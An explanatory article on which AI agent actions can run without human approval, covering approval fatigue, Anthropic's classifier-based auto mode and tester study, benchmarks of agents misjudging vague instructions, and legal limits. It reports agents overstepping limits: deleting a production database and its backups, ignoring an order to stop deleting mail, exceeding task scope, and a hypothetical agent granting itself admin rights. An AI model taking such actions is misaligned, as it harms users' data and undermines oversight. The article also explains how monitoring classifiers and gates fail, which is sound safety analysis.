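# Automatically clearing low-risk AI actions so that people review fewer of them

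## What automatic clearing is and why reviewing every action fails

Automatic clearing means letting some of the actions that an AI system proposes run without a person reviewing them first. It matters for systems that act as well as answer questions, such as a coding agent that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a programmer's computer, a security tool that proposes to lock an employee's account, or an imaging system that drafts a medical report. Many organisations require a person to approve each such action before it takes effect. Automatic clearing reduces that work by sorting the proposals beforehand, so that people review only some of them. How much it reduces safety depends on which harmful actions are cleared and how many of those a person would have stopped.

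A proposed action is a single step that the system has formulated but not yet carried out. For agents, this is usually a tool call. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents, and in its research on agent use it counts each tool call as one action. The reviewer is the person who approves or rejects a proposed action. The clearing layer is the set of rules and models that decide whether a proposed action reaches the reviewer. A cleared action runs without anyone reviewing it first, an escalated action goes to the reviewer, and a blocked action is refused without asking anyone.

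Engineers describe such a layer with a few rates. Coverage is the share of all proposed actions the layer clears. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it clears, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. A layer that cleared every action would have 100% coverage but also a 100% miss rate.

### One action, from proposal to outcome

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base, some on the programmer's own machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. This case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), an engineering article about its coding agent.

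The software around the agent holds the command before it runs and checks for an allow rule, a fixed rule that clears every action matching a pattern. Such a rule would cover reading a file but not deleting shared branches, so the command goes to a classifier, a second model that returns a verdict on the action. Clearing the command would delete the branches, perhaps including some that colleagues still needed. Escalating it would show the programmer the command to approve or reject. Anthropic's classifier blocks it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local copies. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route.

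Automatic clearing depends on a mechanism that holds each action until it is cleared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains free to run, from an effective gate, where the decision controls whether the action runs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case with no such gate. A safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the agent's input, and no separate mechanism held back the deletions.

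### Three designs

An automatic layer can clear safe actions and escalate the rest to a person. Claude Code's Manual mode does this with fixed rules. The agent can read files in its working directories without asking, but most edits, shell commands and network requests prompt the user for approval. The protection from such a layer depends on how well the person judges the actions it escalates.

A layer can also replace the reviewer with a classifier that blocks actions, which is mostly how auto mode in Claude Code works. When the classifier blocks an action it flags as dangerous, the agent tries something else. Claude Code returns to manual approval only when the agent gets stuck, which means three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Reviewer fatigue does little harm in this design, but classifier mistakes can do a lot.

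When an organisation already has two people review each case, software can reduce that to one. For example, some breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a risk score could send the low-risk images to a single reader. Even if this cut the reading work by almost half, coverage as defined above would be zero, because a person would still see every image. If the software wrongly scored an image as low-risk, the patient would lose the second opinion but still have the first. A good safety record for single reading is therefore little evidence that AI actions can safely run with no review.

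### Approval fatigue

The main objection to having a person review every action instead is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as routine requests accumulate. Anthropic describes this in its own users, who click "approve" repeatedly and gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Reviewing every action fails partly because there are too many prompts and partly because the prompts show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files and identified user review as a contributing factor in 105. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of these, and some users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Uninformative prompts were involved in 31 (the two groups overlap). A prompt usually shows a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3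 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reviewer can't see from the prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the standard prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line.

Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services, so developers were somewhat more careful where the danger was plain. But the overall rate was similar for developers who carefully reviewed most or all of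 the agent's code and those who didn't (61% against 67%, a gap well within chance). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). These are self-reports from a volunteer sample. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, though the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

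Records of actual behaviour also suggest that people scrutinise AI actions less as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same repositories, which rules out a general loosening of standards. Better agents could still explain the results, since all four of the main agents received updates during those months and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

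*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds accounts from software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This matters when building a clearing layer from past approvals, because even a long run of approvals may reflect habit or time pressure and is poor evidence that the person thought the action was safe.

Many users respond to the prompts by building a crude clearing layer of their own, which is what they would realistically rely on without a well-built one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% cleared every shell command, and another 43% cleared anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with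 permission checks bypassed.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. If 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97%, so the figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same people do push back in the same program. Still, a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Finding out whether reviewers catch harmful actions requires a test that includes a known harmful action.

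### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic commissioned such a test before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

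The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Given the overall catch rates, they would have caught about 16 if their misses were independent of the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier also tended to get past people. Adding human review of every command to the classifier would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

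Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although Anthropic does not report whether the swap came at a random point, and people who click fast reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers stopped so few commands overall, because those who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six. Other possible reasons are habits from earlier work, the low stakes of a test environment, and commands that are hard to read.

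The table doesn't show that a person would add almost nothing to a classifier that escalates commands for review. The reviewer in such a design would see the 937 commands in the left-hand column, which the classifier flagged. The testers rejected 137 of those (15%). If reviewers treated escalated prompts the way these testers treated ordinary ones, turning the classifier's blocks into questions for a person would cut the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 137. But each tester met the dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, with no warning attached. A reviewer who gets three prompts a day, each with a note on why the layer flagged it, has a different task, which the study did not test.

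Yan's experiment comes closer. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another group of 44 saw only the 10 that a model had escalated, including all 7 overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The result gives no sign that fewer prompts made people more vigilant, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

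Both of Yan's groups caught about four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison (Yan described every action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount), but the difference in catch rates is a good reason not to assume that people's catch rate is fixed at 13.6%.

The Anthropic study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code. They had no data to lose and were being paid to get through a session, which probably lowered their catch rate, while knowing about the evaluation may have raised it. It is also unclear who they were, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the article's text and developers in its chart. The classifier's 89% is hard to interpret too, because Anthropic does not say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If a few recurred many times, the 1,053 sessions amount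 to far fewer separate tests of the classifier. Anthropic also did not publish a false-block rate for these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also sells the product, paid for the study, and published the results in its announcement of the change that those results support. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant clicking. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of the company's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

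### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work, unlike the tester study. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a running service's live database has a severity of 7. At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested.

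Users chose the mode for these sessions rather than being assigned one at random, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Sessions close to production databases may therefore be more common in Manual mode, and may produce worse accidents no matter who approves the commands. Long unattended tasks in auto mode could bias the comparison in the other direction. The manual group may also include many users whose own allow rules had already cleared most of the agent's actions.

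Another limitation is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, it flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 4 in 100 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would turn up in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.096% of auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Nothing suggests that the true figures look like that, but the comparison can't establish on its own that auto mode caused its lower reported rate.

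### The careful reviewer

All of this evidence concerns typical reviewers, and a careful one may well do better than the classifier. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then mistaken something the user said for permission. A person has the advantage here, because the programmer who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether they meant it to cover overwriting the shared history. The August announcement keeps this reservation and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

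Nobody can review everything that closely. In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a study Anthropic made of its own staff, relaying an estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. The argument for automatic clearing is that reviewers who skip the routine actions have time for the dangerous ones.

People in high-stakes settings may not then use the time that way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what a change alters, less often skipped close review when approving destructive commands, access to secrets or regulated data, and changes to production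 settings.

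## Deciding which actions may be cleared

Clearing routine actions gives reviewers time for dangerous ones only if the clearing layer can tell them apart. Most guidance starts by treating risk as a combination of the likelihood that an action goes wrong and the harm it would then do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility, scope and access to sensitive data as factors in harm, and the agent's autonomy and the task's complexity as factors in likelihood. Access to outside systems counts toward both. The framework rates whole deployments, but a clearing layer has to rate each command or payment and so needs criteria that software can check one action at a time.

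### Reversibility

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with little effort. An engineer measures this by working out which command or backup would undo the action, how long that would take, and whether anyone has tried it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation. The user can move a meeting after it is scheduled, but can't undo an email once the recipient has read it.

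A way to undo an action is useful only if the agent can't destroy it too. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at PocketOS that reportedly deleted the production database and its volume-level backups while working on a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of a live system). Anyone who had rated the deletion as reversible because backups existed would have been wrong.

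Reversibility is also a poor way to judge actions that only read data. An agent that opens a password file leaves nothing to undo, but the password may now appear in a log or in the agent's next message. Some reversible actions also do damage before anyone reverses them. If an agent turns off an alert, someone can turn it back on in a second, but by then an outage may have gone unnoticed all night.

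### Blast radius

Reviewers can often count what an action would affect, known as its blast radius, before it runs. A dry run lists the files that a command would delete, and a dependency map shows which services rely on a setting. The count is least reliable when an action changes a mechanism that many services share, because a command that names one service can still change how traffic reaches all the others. In tests by Ji and colleagues, coding agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on the types of task where the safe action changes a single object, such as an issue or a build file. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure settings such as quotas and alerting. The last figure is rough because the paper's task table lists seven kinds of infrastructure task, but its limitations section mentions only three.

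An action that affects few people can still do serious harm. A wrong medical report affects one patient, and a fraudulent transfer may empty one account. The clearing layer therefore needs to estimate how severe the harm could be, as well as how many people it could affect.

### Whether the user authorised this action on this target

The user who says "clean up old branches" has authorised some deletions but hasn't said which. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, published in July 2026, to measure what coding agents do with such instructions. It has 69 families of operations tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The wording of each task varies in three ways:

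- Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully specified action to a vague wish.
- Target certainty has four levels, from an object's full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels, a contained setting or a shared or production one.

That makes 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Every version of a task has the same environment and correct action, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. The agents ran without approval prompts, and fixed checks compared the state of the environment before and after. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

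The study tested five combinations of agent and model, which acted in roughly 48% to 83% of runs. When they acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, which is 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The table gives pooled results for the runs in which the agent acted. Some runs contain both kinds of error, so the two categories overlap.

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
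|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent at its clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained setting | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production setting | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

A vague target caused far more damage than a vague intention. The agents acted about as often when a production system was mentioned (64.0% of runs) as when it wasn't (65.5%). An agent's willingness to act is therefore little evidence that the stakes are low, so the clearing layer has to make its own assessment of how much damage an action could do.

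Most of the prompts are vague by design, and a script generated the variants by swapping phrases, so these percentages aren't incident rates. The blast-radius variants differed only in wording, so an agent that inspected its environment would have found the same objects in both. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and stronger models may guess less.

The results suggest a simple check on targets. The layer can count the objects that fit the user's description and, if there is more than one, escalate the action and show the reviewer the candidates. Even if only one object fits, the user may have withdrawn permission or never had the authority to give it.

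Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether guardrails (automated checks on an agent's actions) can tell when permission is valid. Each of their 50 scenarios fixes one operation, including the amount and recipient, and changes only the evidence of permission. A refund might be covered by an active delegation in one version and a revoked one in another. Two versions of each scenario are lawful and two are forbidden. A classifier that always treats refunds as risky therefore gets half of the versions of a refund scenario wrong, because the refund is the same in all four. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 versions and agreed unanimously on 186.

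The main test used 80 lawful and 80 forbidden versions of operations. Two of the eight classifier set-ups, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 correctly. Three others allowed 6 to 17 of the forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the lawful ones. Nemotron, NVIDIA's classifier, allowed 58 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which served as a control, allowed 72; it screens for harmful content, which an unauthorised operation need not contain.

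A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, OpenFGA and Cedar, whose own software supplies the correct answers.

| Classifier | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree prevented that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

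Jing and colleagues also found that a malfunctioning classifier can look cautious. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its verdict, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 inputs. The test blocked any operation without a usable decision, so almost no forbidden operations got through, but only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones did.

The perfect scores probably overstate how well the two best classifiers would work in practice. The test gives each classifier the policy and the evidence together, whereas a working layer has to find the delegation and learn whether someone has revoked it. The researchers also drafted the scenarios with AI help, and the public examples may have been in the models' training data. Where an organisation already has a formal access policy, its policy engine can check directly whether an action is permitted, and a language model would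 mostly add errors. The model is more useful when the only evidence of permission is what someone wrote in a chat, though it can misread that evidence, as Anthropic's classifier did in most of the misses that were examined.

### Whether data or effects leave a trusted boundary

A trusted boundary surrounds the systems an organisation controls or vouches for. The layer can compare an action's destination with a list of approved hosts and recipients, and check whether the data being sent has a label such as "confidential". A sandbox makes the check much easier, because actions inside it can't reach outside files or networks.

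Both the lists and the labels have gaps. IMDA warns that an agent may disclose sensitive data because it fails to recognise the data as sensitive, and a layer that relies on labels will miss that data if nobody labelled it. An approved destination may also have unexpected readers. For example, a company might approve its code-hosting site when one of its repositories there is public. An action's effects can also cross the boundary later. Writing a script to a project folder looks local, but a build server may run the script overnight with access to production.

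### Where the parameters came from

Suppose an agent proposes to pay an invoice. The payment looks the same whether the account number came from the company's supplier records or from the email asking for the money, but a fraudster may have chosen the number in the email. IMDA recommends taint tracing, a method of mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For a single action, this means marking anything from a web page, email or support ticket as untrusted, along with every value derived from it.

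The marks spread quickly because an agent that has read one web page may be influenced by it in everything it does afterwards. A strict rule would therefore escalate most of the session's actions. A narrower rule checks only the parameters that determine who benefits or what code runs, such as a recipient, an account number or a download address. It clears more routine work but misses subtler influence, such as a page that persuades the agent to delete the wrong one of two trusted files.

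Some wrong parameters have no source. IMDA gives the example of an agent that hallucinates an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order too much or too little stock. A layer that checks only for untrusted sources would let the figure through, so the layer should also escalate important values that it can't trace to any source.

### The model's confidence

Many designs clear an action when the model's confidence is high enough. Confidence is easy to use because it is a single number, taken either from the model's own statement or from the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. But it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong action would do. The expected loss from an action is (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the action is right and *L* is the loss if it is wrong.

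If an agent is 99% sure it should delete a database, and rebuilding it after a mistake would take 400 hours, the expected loss is 0.01 × 400, or 4 hours. If the same agent is 70% sure that it has drafted a reply correctly, and a bad draft wastes five minutes of the user's time, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 minutes. The expected loss from the deletion is 160 times larger, even though the agent is much surer about the deletion than the draft. The agent would have to be about 99.994% sure of the deletion for the expected losses to be equal, and no one could verify that figure without many thousands of comparable cases.

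The calculation also assumes that actions scored at 99% are right 99% of the time. If they are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss from the deletion rises to 40 hours. The score may also reflect only the agent's confidence that a command will run without error, even when the agent has no idea whether the user wanted it.

Low confidence is still a good reason to escalate. *Ask or Assume* (2026), a study of coding agents that judge their own uncertainty, reports that its multi-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. But models differ widely in how often they ask. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 38.3% or 44.5% of runs, depending on the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%, so a layer that escalated only when the model expressed doubt would have escalated almost none of its runs.

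### Fixed tiers or judgement in context

The simplest way to apply these criteria is to sort types of action into tiers in advance. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions are also cleared without review, but the operator gets a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. The guidance recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act.

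Fixed tiers are predictable and take little compute, and an attacker can't use persuasion to change an action's tier. But the lawful and forbidden refunds in the study by Jing and colleagues would fall into the same tier. Running all refunds automatically would let the forbidden ones through, while requiring approval would make a person review every lawful one. A tier may also group actions that differ greatly in scale, because "edit a configuration file" covers changes to both a colour scheme and the routing of all customer traffic.

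A classifier that reads the context can separate these cases, but its errors are harder to predict. The gap between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B suggests that the severity of this problem depends heavily on the model. It seems sensible to use fixed rules when the type of action is almost enough to decide whether to clear it, such as reading a public file or deleting a production database, and to use judgement for actions in between. The fixed rules should take precedence, so that a persuasive context can make the layer stricter about a dangerous action but never more lenient.

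Clearing an action only if it passes every criterion is safer than combining the criteria into one average score. With an average, a transfer of customer records to an unknown address could be cleared because good scores for being precise, confidently chosen and limited to one file outweighed the bad score for its destination.

### Actions that should never be cleared

IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also includes atypical behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Taken literally, the list would send every email and small payment to a reviewer and bring back approval fatigue. IMDA itself suggests letting users set limits, such as a purchase amount. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should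 be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes a narrower list for banks. People would review suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties, while the agent would handle document assembly and internal workflow updates. His company sells to banks, but the distinction is reasonable.

No layer should clear a few kinds of action, such as destroying data that has no independent backup, sending secrets outside the organisation or moving large sums to a new recipient. The same applies to any change to the agent's own permissions, the clearing rules or the logs of what the agent did. These changes may look minor, but an agent that can make them can clear all its other actions itself.

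Some of these actions should go to a reviewer, and others should be blocked, as with Claude Code's block rules. Escalation makes sense when the reviewer might know something that makes the action acceptable, for example that the database is a discarded copy. Blocking is better when the reviewer has no authority to allow the action. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, so requests for such permissions shouldn't be shown to users, who might approve them when tired. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the action has to stay on hold. AWS recommends passing the action to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

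### Eight actions from a cloud-operations agent

Suppose an engineer tells an agent: "The checkout service in staging is slow. Restart server 4, find the cause and clear out what we don't need." The agent, which can reach both staging and production, proposes eight actions.

| Proposed action | Decision | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Read the last hour of the staging service's logs | Clear | Boundary: the data stays in a system the agent may read |
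| Restart staging server 4 | Clear | Authorisation: the engineer named the action and the target |
| Save a draft report on the cause, with 70% confidence | Clear | Reversibility: the engineer can edit or discard it |
| Delete three "old" disk snapshots, with 99% confidence | Escalate | Authorisation: the engineer didn't say which snapshots |
| Change a routing rule that staging shares with production | Escalate | Blast radius: a mistake would reach customers |
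| Send a log extract to an outside supplier's support desk | Escalate | Boundary: the extract may contain customer data |
| Run a repair script from an address found in a log entry | Block | Origin: an outsider may have written the entry |
| Give itself an administrator role to finish faster | Block | Never cleared: the agent would be changing its own limits |

The third and fourth actions show that an agent's confidence matters little in deciding which actions may be cleared. The agent is more confident about the snapshots than about its report, but a wrong report wastes only a few minutes, while a wrong deletion may be permanent. If the engineer had named the three snapshots and the company kept tested copies out of the agent's reach, the layer could clear that deletion too.

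Two of the decisions are debatable. Web servers often record text that visitors send, so an attacker can plant an address in a log. Still, a team that runs the script in a sandbox first might prefer to escalate the action. The restart is safe to clear only if nobody else is using server 4, and none of the criteria would show that unless the layer checked for active sessions.

### Limits set by law

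The law may prohibit an organisation from automatically clearing an action, even one it is confident is safe. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it can allow automatic clearing. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exemptions in areas such as policing and border control). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but most coding agents fall outside the category. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated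 products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts automatic clearing more directly. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter.

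Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that reviewers nearly always follow.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software to review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional has to make that decision. The law has no matching ban on approvals, so an insurer can automatically clear requests that plainly meet its criteria and escalate the rest. Approvals carry less risk for patients, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment.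 Slow escalation can also be a problem, because the law covers delay as well as denial.

In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asks for controls in proportion to risk. In its proposed guidelines, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), it told institutions to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. MAS published the final version on October 7, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as in proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. The guidelines apply in two phases, from October 2027 and October 2028. MAS will also consult in 2027 on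 further guidance for AI agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

These guidelines grade uses of AI, and one use can include both harmless and dangerous actions. MAS's SAFR framework of July 2026 comes closer to a clearing layer, because no action runs until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. But the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

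### Normal chest X-rays in the United Kingdom

The UK is debating whether software should report a chest X-ray as normal with no radiologist looking at it, leaving radiologists to read the rest. This is technically plausible but has no settled legal basis. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) give the case for it in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The UK is 30% short of radiologists, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. One product, made by Oxipit, already has a European CE mark for this use.

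Nash and colleagues read the UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations as requiring a human operator to sign off each report, which would make autonomous reporting currently illegal however accurate the software is. Accuracy is a separate dispute, which depends on where the software's threshold is set. Nash and colleagues propose that regulators, radiologists, patients and manufacturers work out what evidence would justify changing the rules.

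They also see data-protection law as an obstacle, and read Article 22 of the GDPR as a right to opt out of automated decisions. The Court of Justice reads the EU version more strictly, as a prohibition with exceptions. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the article with rules that are generally looser but keep tighter limits on decisions using health data. A hospital would therefore need to do more than provide an opt-out form.

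Nobody has settled who would be responsible for a missed cancer. The instructions for existing radiology software typically hold the health professional using it responsible for every resulting decision, which makes little sense if no professional sees the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable, and others the hospital trust that installed the software. Nash and colleagues expect the courts to settle part of this, so the first hospitals to clear reports automatically would not know their liability in advance.

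There is no agreed definition of the action to be cleared. In one study, an X-ray counted as normal only if it showed no abnormality at all, including chronic changes, and images with minor findings were called "unremarkable". A wider definition would clear more images but also let through more mistakes. A patient with a normal X-ray may also still be ill. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, and software that receives only the image can't take the smoking or symptoms into account. UK rules require a report to cover what the findings mean for the patient, so a report that only labels the image "normal" may be incomplete even if the label is correct.

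## Building the layer that routes each action

Once an organisation has decided what to clear, it needs software that applies the decision to each action before the action runs. Running every check on every action would be slow and expensive, so builders usually put the checks in order and let an action leave as soon as one of them settles it. For a coding agent, a sensible order is:

1. Hard limits. Deny rules block certain actions outright, and a sandbox restricts what the rest can reach.
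2. Allow rules, which clear narrow kinds of harmless action.
3. A fast classifier, which clears most of what remains.
4. A slower classifier, which re-examines whatever the fast one flagged.
5. A person, who decides the few cases left over.

Speed is one reason for this order. Matching a command against a rule takes almost no time, a classifier adds a model call, and a person may take minutes. The other reason is that later checks can correct only some mistakes. The slower classifier can still clear an action that the fast one wrongly flagged, but no later check will catch an action that an allow rule wrongly cleared. Allow rules therefore need to be narrow, and the fast classifier should flag anything doubtful.

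Deny rules come first so that neither a careless allow rule nor a model persuaded to take a forbidden action can override them. Claude Code checks deny rules, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*). Specific rules get no priority over general ones, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

The sandbox keeps working while the action runs, so it isn't really a step in the sequence. The operating system enforces it, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. According to Soldani, however, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in file and web tools or local MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other software). Claude can also retry a command outside the sandbox if the permission mode or an allow rule permits it.

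### The three tiers of auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code follows most of this order. Anthropic describes three tiers in its March article:

- Safe tools and user rules. Claude Code clears tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with any action that matches a user's allow rule.
- Edits inside the project. Claude Code clears these because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change to the code.
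- Everything else. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere and new subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) go to the classifier.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code. For example, it suspends a rule that allows every Python command but keeps one that allows only `npm test`. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. A narrow rule can also allow a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users who worry about this can turn on a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands, so that almost every command goes to the classifier.

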